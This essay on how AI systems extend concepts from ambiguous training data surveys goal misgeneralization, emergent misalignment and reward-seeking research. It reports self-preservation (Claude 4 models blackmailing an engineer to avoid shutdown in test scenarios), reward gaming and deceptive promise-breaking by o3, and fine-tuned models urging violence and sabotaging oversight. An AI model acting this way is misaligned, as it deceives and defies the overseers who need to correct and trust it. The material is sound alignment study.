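The order of the arguments can matter even for someone who reasons carefully. Suppose a person will accept any plausible principle that doesn't conflict with those they already hold, and that they hear two:

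- Anyone who could still recover is alive.
- Anyone whose brain has stopped working is dead.

Suppose also that a future clinic can restart some stopped brains. If the person hears the first principle first, they will accept it and reject the second, so a patient awaiting treatment counts as alive. If they hear the second first, the same patient counts as dead. Each result is consistent, and nothing in the procedure shows which order is right. The person could reconsider both principles together, but would need another reason to prefer one.

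Yudkowsky replied that an AI should act where the results of reflection agree and hold back where they don't. In the example, both orders count a walking, talking person as alive and a skeleton as dead. This resembles a cautious learner abstaining when its candidates disagree. The critics answer that very little agreement may be left once people with different experiences have reflected for long enough. That is possible, but people's present agreement about clear cases is some evidence against it, at least for modest amounts of reflection. One could also limit the reflection, for example to what people would say if they had ten times as long to think.

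Defenders also reply that several different outcomes may all be good. If a thousand thoughtful people could discuss the future for as long as they liked, small accidents might lead them to any of several plans, most of which might still be far better than one chosen without regard to what people want. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that without a unique answer, every answer is equally good. But it requires some way to recognise bad outcomes, since a chain of persuasive arguments can also lead people to a terrible plan. The judgement that rules out such a plan may have to come from people as they are now.

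### How much each position needs

The positions in this debate require very different numbers of right answers.

| Position | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A perfect extension is possible | A right answer for every case |
| Repeated training can settle every case, as in Flint's argument | A right answer for every case in the chosen set |
| A cautious extension is possible | Right answers for the cases the system doesn't abstain on |
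| The world supplies natural concepts | Clear central cases, though borders can stay fuzzy |
| An adequate extension is enough | Some clearly acceptable results and some clearly unacceptable ones |
| A machine without human values can't extend concepts as people would | Novel cases that people's values would settle |

Open texture and disagreement refute only the first position. Flint's set can leave out the open cases, and the other positions need only clear ones. Everyone in this debate accepts that clear cases exist, except anyone who follows Kripke's sceptic in doubting that even "plus" has a definite meaning.

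People may have several acceptable versions of a concept and no single true one, so a cautious learner needs a small adjustment. It could include every acceptable version among its candidates and answer only where they all agree. It would then never contradict an acceptable version, but it would abstain more often as the number of versions grew.

Miles's argument depends on there being right answers. A machine that doesn't know people's purposes can get a case wrong only if those purposes determine the answer, as they did at the paragliding event. If people's values leave a case open, even a machine that knew those values perfectly couldn't work out the answer. It would lack the authority to choose one, which only people could give it.

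## Experiments in which the training data fit more than one concept

Experimenters can avoid the question of whether a correct extension exists by choosing the right answer themselves. They make two features agree in every training example, train a system, and then test it on examples where the features disagree to see which one it follows. The best-known experiment of this kind uses a video game.

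### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the game by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

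When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the monsters, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues think it may be more dangerous than plain incompetence, because a capable system can bring about very bad outcomes.

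The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right, so the researchers built levels in which it could pass through that wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. The training method also used a second component, called a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no detectable difference to them. The same reward had therefore led two parts of one system to extend the concept wrongly in different ways.

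The failure rate needs careful interpretation because a character running right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a script that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage could easily have come from avoiding monsters.

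Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In a separate replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Other tasks needed more varied training data. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large area. This remedy also requires somebody to realize that the coin's position should vary.

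### Smiling faces marked "sad"

Aligned AI, the company that Armstrong and Gorman founded, released a test in 2022 for methods that must work without such variety in the labelled data. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes three sets of pictures. The labelled set follows Armstrong's example, with "HAPPY" on every smiling face and "SAD" on every unsmiling one. An unlabelled set contains all four combinations of face and word, and a third set, with equal numbers of each combination, is used for scoring. A method has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, without those two features being specified.

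The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word conflict. A method that succeeds at a low mix rate is more impressive because it has fewer conflicting pictures to learn from.

Even if both classifiers rely only on the word, they will average 75% on this test, because one will always be right and the other will be right half the time. Aligned AI reported that its method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% over mix rates from 0 to 30%.

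One reader thought the task was more about sorting pictures into groups than extending a concept. A program could divide the unlabelled pictures into four clusters, find the two that resemble the labelled pictures, and use the clusters to build both classifiers. Another reader asked how to stop contestants from cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only faces and the other only words. The reply was that contestants would be asked not to, because cropping would use their own knowledge of what the features are. The rule is fair, but it also shows how easy the problem becomes for anyone who has that knowledge.

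### What unlabelled pictures can show

Armstrong's paired digits contain hundreds of fragments that a rule could use, so a learner needs some help deciding which features to consider. Even if the fragments are as large as half a digit, four rules fit the labels, each using the left or right half of the top or bottom digit. Different unlabelled pictures would be needed to tell different rules apart.

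| Unlabelled pictures | Rules that come apart |
|---|---|
| A zero above a one, or a one above a zero | Top halves from bottom halves |
| Two digits, each with a zero's left half and a one's right half | Left halves from right halves |
| Both kinds | All four |

A learner that sees only the first kind of picture can treat "left half of the top digit" and "right half of the top digit" as one candidate, because both always give the same classification. It could do the same with the two halves of a smile. Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that looking for only two candidates in the pictures of faces is also a human judgement about which features matter.

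*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the same idea precise by counting two functions as the same candidate if they give the same answer on every unlabelled example. With ten unlabelled pictures and yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, however many functions fit the labels.

This is a useful practical reply to the argument that endlessly many concepts fit any finite evidence, because most differences between those concepts never show up in the cases at hand. But a difference missing from the unlabelled data can still show up later. If no picture shows a mirror-imaged dog, the learner will merge concepts of "healthy" that differ only on mirror-imaged dogs.

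### Diversify and Disambiguate, step by step

Lee and colleagues turned this idea into a training procedure called DivDis. Their running example is a classifier trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand, which might have learned to tell apart the animals or just the backgrounds.

1. Collect labelled examples, plus unlabelled ones from the new situation, such as some cows in a desert.
2. Train one network with two or more outputs, called *heads*, that share most of the network. Every head has to match the labels.
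3. At the same time, push the heads' answers on the unlabelled examples towards statistical independence.
4. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
5. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

Training in steps 2 and 3 minimises a single total, or *loss*:

Σᵢ fit(i) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σᵢ balance(i)

The fit term measures head *i*'s errors on the labelled examples. I(i, j) is the *mutual information* between heads *i* and *j*, or how much one head's answer on an unlabelled example reveals about the other's. The balance term keeps each head's overall share of "cow" answers close to an expected figure, so that a head can't differ from the others just by labelling every new example "camel". The two λs weight these terms.

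Suppose each of two heads answers "cow" half the time. The mutual information between their answers is 1 bit if they always agree and zero if they agree on half the examples. It is 1 bit again if they never agree, because each head's answer can still be inferred from the other's. Lee and colleagues chose this measure over simple disagreement because a head that reverses all of another's answers is relying on the same features.

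The method was tested on photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, altered so that in the labelled data each kind of bird appeared only against its usual background. The table gives each method's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

| Method, with two networks or heads | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same, using extra labels to choose between them | 36.0% |
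| An earlier method for making networks differ | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row supports Armstrong's view that having the right candidate is harder than choosing it. The extra labels hardly helped when both networks had learned much the same thing. DivDis did better with as few as four labels from the new situation than two other methods did with 128.

In another test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and in the training data zeros always appeared next to cars and ones next to trucks. When the test pictures mixed these pairs, standard methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis got over 75% right. One label was enough to identify the better head. DivDis also reached 90.4% accuracy at recognising tumours in images from a hospital that was not in its labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best of five alternatives.

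### Where the method fails

DivDis did much worse on celebrity photographs, with a worst-case accuracy of 55%. Another method reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it with labels for the misleading feature, but only 40.6% without them.

A more general weakness is that DivDis assumes the intended concepts are independent in the unlabelled data. Suppose the animal and the background conflict in only 10% of the pictures. Two heads that had learned exactly the right concepts would then have a mutual information of

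0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits,

so the loss would penalise the correct answer. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) confirms that performance can drop a lot when the mixture doesn't suit the loss. It also finds that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the network's inductive bias, and that the best choice of network depends on the unlabelled data. An engineer who doesn't know how the features are mixed will have trouble making either choice.

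### Aligned AI's results on CoinRun

Aligned AI applied a similar idea to CoinRun with a method called ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. After the usual training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving reward information. ACE used the recorded images to produce two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. One version of the agent pursued the plain average of the two. For the other, a person looked at two pictures and said which showed a success, and the agent then trained on the matching reward function.

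| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe this as solving the CoinRun challenge, which seems too strong because the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They didn't compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in levels with moved coins, so it isn't clear how many of those misses came from the wrong goal and how many from monsters. ACE also had access to levels with moved coins, which the standard agent never saw before the test. Still, there is good evidence that the ACE agent's goal had changed. In a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed.

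Outside checks were limited. According to a footnote, an author of the original CoinRun study considered the scoring method reasonable, but this is not a replication. Kahn (2023), in an article for Fortune, qualified the result with "if it holds up in real-world testing". In its announcement, *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly*, Aligned AI promised that the algorithm would soon be available for testing, while the 2023 paper called it proprietary. According to EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, ACE and related methods became patents and products for the company.

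### Later ways of generating candidates

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method more fully, gives its loss function and notes that a patent is pending. ACE makes the heads disagree only where they already disagree most, instead of making them independent everywhere. The user sets a minimum mix rate. If that is 10% and there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures, the method picks the 50 on which the first head leans most towards NO and the second towards YES, and another 50 that show the reverse pattern. It trains the heads to be surer of those answers and does not push them to disagree on the other 900 pictures.

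Daniels and colleagues compared methods on six sets of images or text at mix rates from 10% to 100%. DivDis did best when the features conflicted half the time, and a rival method that maximizes disagreement did best when they always conflicted. ACE with a minimum of 10% beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10%, but did worse as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it beat them at every rate from 50% up but did badly at lower rates. So the user's guess about the mix rate still matters, although the researchers also offer a way to estimate it without labels.

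These comparisons used the test labels to match each head to a concept, so they measure whether the right candidate was present, but not how easily a person could have picked it out. The method also relies partly on Wentworth's hypothesis, because it tends to draw boundaries through regions with few examples and assumes that human concepts have their boundaries there too. In an early trial with language models, it did about as well as existing methods at detecting tampered measurements, the same problem as in the example of the camera in the vault.

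Other researchers have looked for candidates among the many models that are about equally accurate, known as the *Rashomon set*. *REALITrees* (2026) does this for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions about it. It lists every tree with nearly the best accuracy and collects people's answers on the cases where the trees disagree. The complete list includes plausible candidates that a committee of randomly varied models can miss. Nobody can make such a list for a large neural network, but *DIVERSE* (2026) searches for some members of the set by adding small adjustable layers to a trained network. On handwritten digits, chest X-rays and small photographs, it found variants that were about as accurate as the original but gave different answers. The search does not ensure that any variant matches a concept people would recognise.

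The theory of choosing among candidates is better developed. Some learners ask only about cases on which the surviving candidates disagree, a strategy that dates from 1994. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) explains that the number of labels these learners need depends on the *disagreement coefficient*. The coefficient is based on all the concepts that differ from the true one on at most a share *r* of cases. It equals the share of cases on which at least two of these concepts disagree, divided by *r*. For concepts of the form "YES up to *t*", with cases spread evenly along a line, the coefficient is about 2, so once every surviving concept is wrong on at most 1% of cases, only about 2% of cases are still worth asking about.

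### What the experimenters already knew

These experiments show that a system can find the intended concept even when its labelled data fit another concept equally well, which counters the view that ambiguous labels make this impossible. But the systems needed other information to do so, and the experimenters supplied most of it through their design of the test.

The researchers knew that the face and the word were the features that mattered, so they made unlabelled pictures in which the two conflicted. They usually trained two heads because they were looking for two concepts, and they had labels to check whether each head had found one. For a concept like "healthy", nobody has a list of the features that might conflict, and the unlabelled cases may not separate the ones that matter. The human answer was also easy to give, since anyone can tell whether a picture shows a character reaching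 a coin, but in the vault example people may be unable to tell which of two predicted videos shows a safe diamond.

The need for unlabelled examples is also a problem when the first mistake does serious harm. Kahn gives the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk. According to Kahn, the car's training data had shown pedestrians only in crosswalks. ACE needed 50 levels to find the coin, and Armstrong told Kahn that half as many might be enough, but a car has to respond correctly to the first pedestrian it meets outside a crosswalk. Aligned AI eventually aimed to build a system that needed no unlabelled examples.

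One way to rely less on knowing the features in advance is to train a model on many different misleading correlations and hope that it learns to handle new ones too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tried this with two fairly small models that take pictures and text. As the variety of misleading correlations in training grew, the models got better at handling kinds they had never seen. They also got worse at ordinary pictures, perhaps because they had learned new shortcuts.

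Armstrong doesn't think the problem is solved. In *Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 essay, he argues that today's systems still stretch whatever concepts they got from training, while engineers patch the failures. He distinguishes the ability to notice that a situation is unfamiliar from the ability to pick out the features that matter in it. In the discussion of the essay, he adds that once a problem becomes a benchmark, modifying an AI to solve it is generally easy. That also applies to the faces and the coin, where the choice of benchmark had already determined which features mattered.

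## How language models extend what they are taught

The researchers who built the tests with the coin and the smiling faces knew beforehand which two features would appear together in training but not in the test. A company that adapts a language model for a particular job usually doesn't know this. It *fine-tunes* the model, which means training an already capable model further on a smaller set of examples, and those examples may fit concepts that nobody at the company has considered.

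### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but its answers to questions unrelated to programming changed too. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people who needed money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

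Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that it doesn't depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question came with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model misbehave broadly, while training on correct answers did not. One copy trained on bad car maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money, and it suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

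Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones. For health advice, it was enough for a quarter of the data set to be wrong, but for code the share had to be about three quarters.

The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model received only a score for each answer, with wrong answers scoring higher, so it couldn't have copied a malicious style from examples. When the team instead trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, the model didn't misbehave on the main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

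It is still hard to say how large the effect is. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies use from fewer than ten to about fifty test questions, and that the results depend on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the threshold. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and tested them on 3,202 items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, such as deceiving people or giving dangerous instructions.

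*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is also more brittle than earlier studies suggested and highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. This is a good reason to distrust any single percentage, but the paper's experiments also produced misalignment from narrow training.

### Which concept the models had extended

The insecure-code examples fit at least three instructions: "put security flaws in code", "harm the person who asks" and "act like a villain". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found no broad misbehaviour when they presented the insecure code as educational. The code still had flaws, but the person asking now had a good reason to want them. The models therefore seem to have extended something about the purpose behind the code, not just the habit of writing it.

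Wang and colleagues looked for this concept inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, in this case 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 features that had become most active after training on wrong answers and artificially strengthened each one in the original model. The most effective was a feature they called the "toxic persona", which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

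Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. A villain would give bad medical advice, bad legal advice and insecure code, so strengthening the villain character makes the wrong answers in the training data more likely, along with everything else a villain would say. The written reasoning of some of the o3-mini models mentioned a "bad boy persona".

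*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that one can extract such a persona from a model before fine-tuning. The persona is therefore a more plausible cause of misalignment than a pattern found only in misaligned models, which could be a by-product.

The villain explanation fits other data sets less well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malice in the strange tastes, but this is a guess. Domingues and colleagues mention a similar result from Betley and colleagues' December 2025 work, which used individually harmless facts that together implied a persona. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause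 of emergent misalignment as unresolved, with some researchers favouring personas, others the intent that the data imply, and others the training process itself.

Wang and colleagues call the original result surprising because "producing insecure code" and "being generally evil" are such different descriptions. The result may be more predictable now. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule for one narrow task, looking for a model that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Such a model may exist, but training didn't readily produce it.

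Wang and colleagues also found a possible early warning. The toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, while the model still scored zero for misbehaviour. Engineers would have to know which feature to watch to use this warning.

### Steering the extension

Tan and colleagues also found a simple way to influence which of two concepts a model extends. They trained GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems with answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then replied in Spanish and in capitals even to ordinary English prompts.

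They then repeated the training with one sentence added before each problem: "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the sentence for testing, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. A model trained on the same answers, but with an added sentence about capitals instead, answered in Spanish without capitals when that sentence was removed.

Tan and colleagues call this *inoculation prompting*. They think it works because the added sentence already accounts for the Spanish, so there is less pressure during training to change how the model speaks in general. The method wasn't perfectly selective, because the sentence about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to use capitals, though this didn't happen with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model.

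The method also reduced emergent misalignment. When the added sentence was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks or on unpopular tastes misbehaved much less in other situations but kept the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code. The meaning of the sentence mattered, because a similar one that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect.

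A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the prompts that most strongly bring out the unwanted trait before training work best. Such prompts can be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that standard prompts often failed to bring out bad advice or broad misbehaviour, possibly because the untrained model refused to comply. The researchers had to try ten rewordings before settling on "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

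Unlike the methods for the faces and the coin, inoculation doesn't need examples in which the two features conflict. But somebody has to name the unwanted trait, which is easy for Spanish but would have been hard for insecure code before anyone had seen the result. The same seems true of the alternatives that Tan and colleagues list, such as rewriting the training answers or intervening on the network's internal activity during training, as Casademunt and colleagues did in 2025.

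Inoculation may also leave the unwanted extension in place. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misbehaviour, although this prompt mentions only insecure code and had not appeared in training. A model could therefore pass tests with ordinary prompts and still misbehave when something in the prompt is related to its training.

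Engineers can also try to correct a model afterwards. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* describes an equally rapid recovery in other experiments, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Wang and colleagues' result may have a different cause, but a quick recovery is weak evidence that a model has permanently lost the bad concept.

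### What the grader wants and what the developer wants

Reinforcement learning on language models depends on a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's work. Developers hope that the model will learn to do what they intend, but the training also fits the concept "do whatever the grader rewards", because both concepts earn the same score whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

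In CoinRun, researchers could separate the two goals by moving the coin. That approach may fail here, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will get full marks in any new training situation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

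The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents that described a grader's preference as an established fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might take that for a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did in one example. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preference, since the model could then have copied the behaviour.

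Changing one belief at a time also turned out to be misleading. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. So the researchers made two copies of each model with opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists and users prefer a longer one. In the other, the preferences are the other way round. If R is the share of programs that use the compact style, the measurement is

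R(grader prefers compact, users prefer long) − R(users prefer compact, grader prefers long).

The number is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. The experiment directly tests underdetermination because the two concepts matched throughout training but predict different behaviour in the situation the documents create.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In one comparison between the grader and users, the difference for the grader-pleasing model was 81 percentage points. The method identified the right target in most cases, but the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

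They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, while its preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another set claimed the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

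| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. So late in training, the model kept its promise mostly when it believed the grader would reward it for doing so, even though the developer then wanted the opposite.

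An independent check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For one style of code, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese one.

The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The run included no safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 would behave. A result near zero would also be hard to interpret, since the model might have failed to absorb or recall the documents, but a large shift that grows as training continues is much harder to explain away.

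### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic had a similar problem with ambiguous training in its Claude models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that earlier safety training was largely responsible, because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and didn't prepare the models to act on their own with tools such as email.

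The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several data sets and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They give the size of each data set in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
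| The same, with reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning about ethics | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last data set, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, whereas in the test Claude itself has to act. Even so, this data worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test.

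The two methods differed more on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

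Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the principles behind good behaviour. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without the rewriting, the model still misbehaved in 19% of cases, so the advice format alone accomplished little. This gives their explanation some support, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better advice.

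Those written principles are in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January. It generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, though it does contain rules, which the company tries to explain. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself and to find the best action in unforeseen cases. The company also says that by good values it doesn't mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values". This is close to Armstrong's view that people's values are unfinished and that a system has to extend them acceptably.

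In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about blackmail. This supports Anthropic's approach, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare it with training on a constitution of only rules.

Their colleague Jack Lindsey was less hopeful in December, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods carry over much better than others and accept that their tests can't rule out serious misbehaviour in other situations.

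Training aimed at one test can also improve results on others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not targeted, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For each problem, the agents had to improve results on several tests at once, which may have made it harder for a narrow fix to succeed.

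### Knowing a concept and acting on it

The insecure-code experiments support the sceptics' claim that examples don't determine which concept a model learns, since engineers who checked only the code would have missed what else the model had learned. But the experiments also count against Arvan's idea that a model could have learned almost anything. Training on bad advice about cars strengthened much the same persona as training on bad advice about health. If training picked at random among all the functions that fit the examples, the two would have had unrelated side effects.

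Wentworth's hypothesis roughly predicts this regularity, since people also recognise the concept of a villain. Højmark and colleagues describe the user, the developer and the grader as natural abstractions, which are useful for any capable model to represent. But a concept can be natural without being the one people meant. The grader may even be easier to learn than the intended concept, because it determines every reward.

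Miles worried that a system wouldn't have enough information about human values to extend human concepts. Lack of information no longer looks like the main obstacle for language models in familiar cases. A model trained on insecure code could hardly start recommending bank robbery without some grasp of what people consider wicked. But none of these studies tested whether a model could extend "healthy" to an unfamiliar case like the mirror-imaged dog.

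A model can understand a concept and still openly act against it. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late o3 model recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests anyway, described its plan as "explicit deception", and then carried it out by making a promise and breaking it. More teaching about what honesty means would probably not have helped this model, because it already applied the concept correctly.

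Knowledge and behaviour were more closely connected in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, where models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and models trained on the constitution gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" Some of what the models had learned was evidently about a character called Claude, and they didn't always act as that character.

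## What a test of concept extension could establish

Most of the evidence about trained systems consists of scores on sets of test cases. What a good score establishes depends on the number of cases and, even more, on where they came from.

### A perfect score on 300 cases

Suppose a system classifies 300 randomly chosen cases and gets every one right. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of a perfect score would be

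(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1%. Any higher failure rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so statisticians say that the test puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance of a rate below 1%, because that also depends on how likely a low rate was before the test. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases. Putting the failure rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million cases without a mistake.

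The calculation applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. A classifier that had learned to detect snow could get 300 out of 300 on photographs of wolves in winter and then fail on every wolf in summer. The winter result doesn't limit the failure rate in summer, because *p* is the failure rate for one source of photographs. If 2% of the photographs in use are of a kind that the test left out, the overall failure rate could be nearly 3%, with most of the failures in that 2%.

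Drawing test cases from actual use helps, but it mostly misses rare cases. If one photograph in a thousand shows a wolf on grass, a random sample of 300 will contain none about 74% of the time. A tester could collect 300 photographs of wolves on grass, but only if they already suspected that grass might cause errors.

### Testing for the rule itself

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make a stronger claim in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. They apply Kripke's argument about plus and quus to language model benchmarks, and conclude that success on any finite set of cases, however unusual, doesn't show that a model has learned a rule, because adding cases only makes the finite record longer. People at least have a community that keeps correcting them, but a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgements and can't correct a model in this way.

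Their remedy is to test separately for the abilities that someone who had the rule would need. *Abstraction* means replacing particular quantities with variables, and *application* means using the resulting formula on new values. *Composition* combines several operations, and *recursion* applies a procedure repeatedly to its own output.

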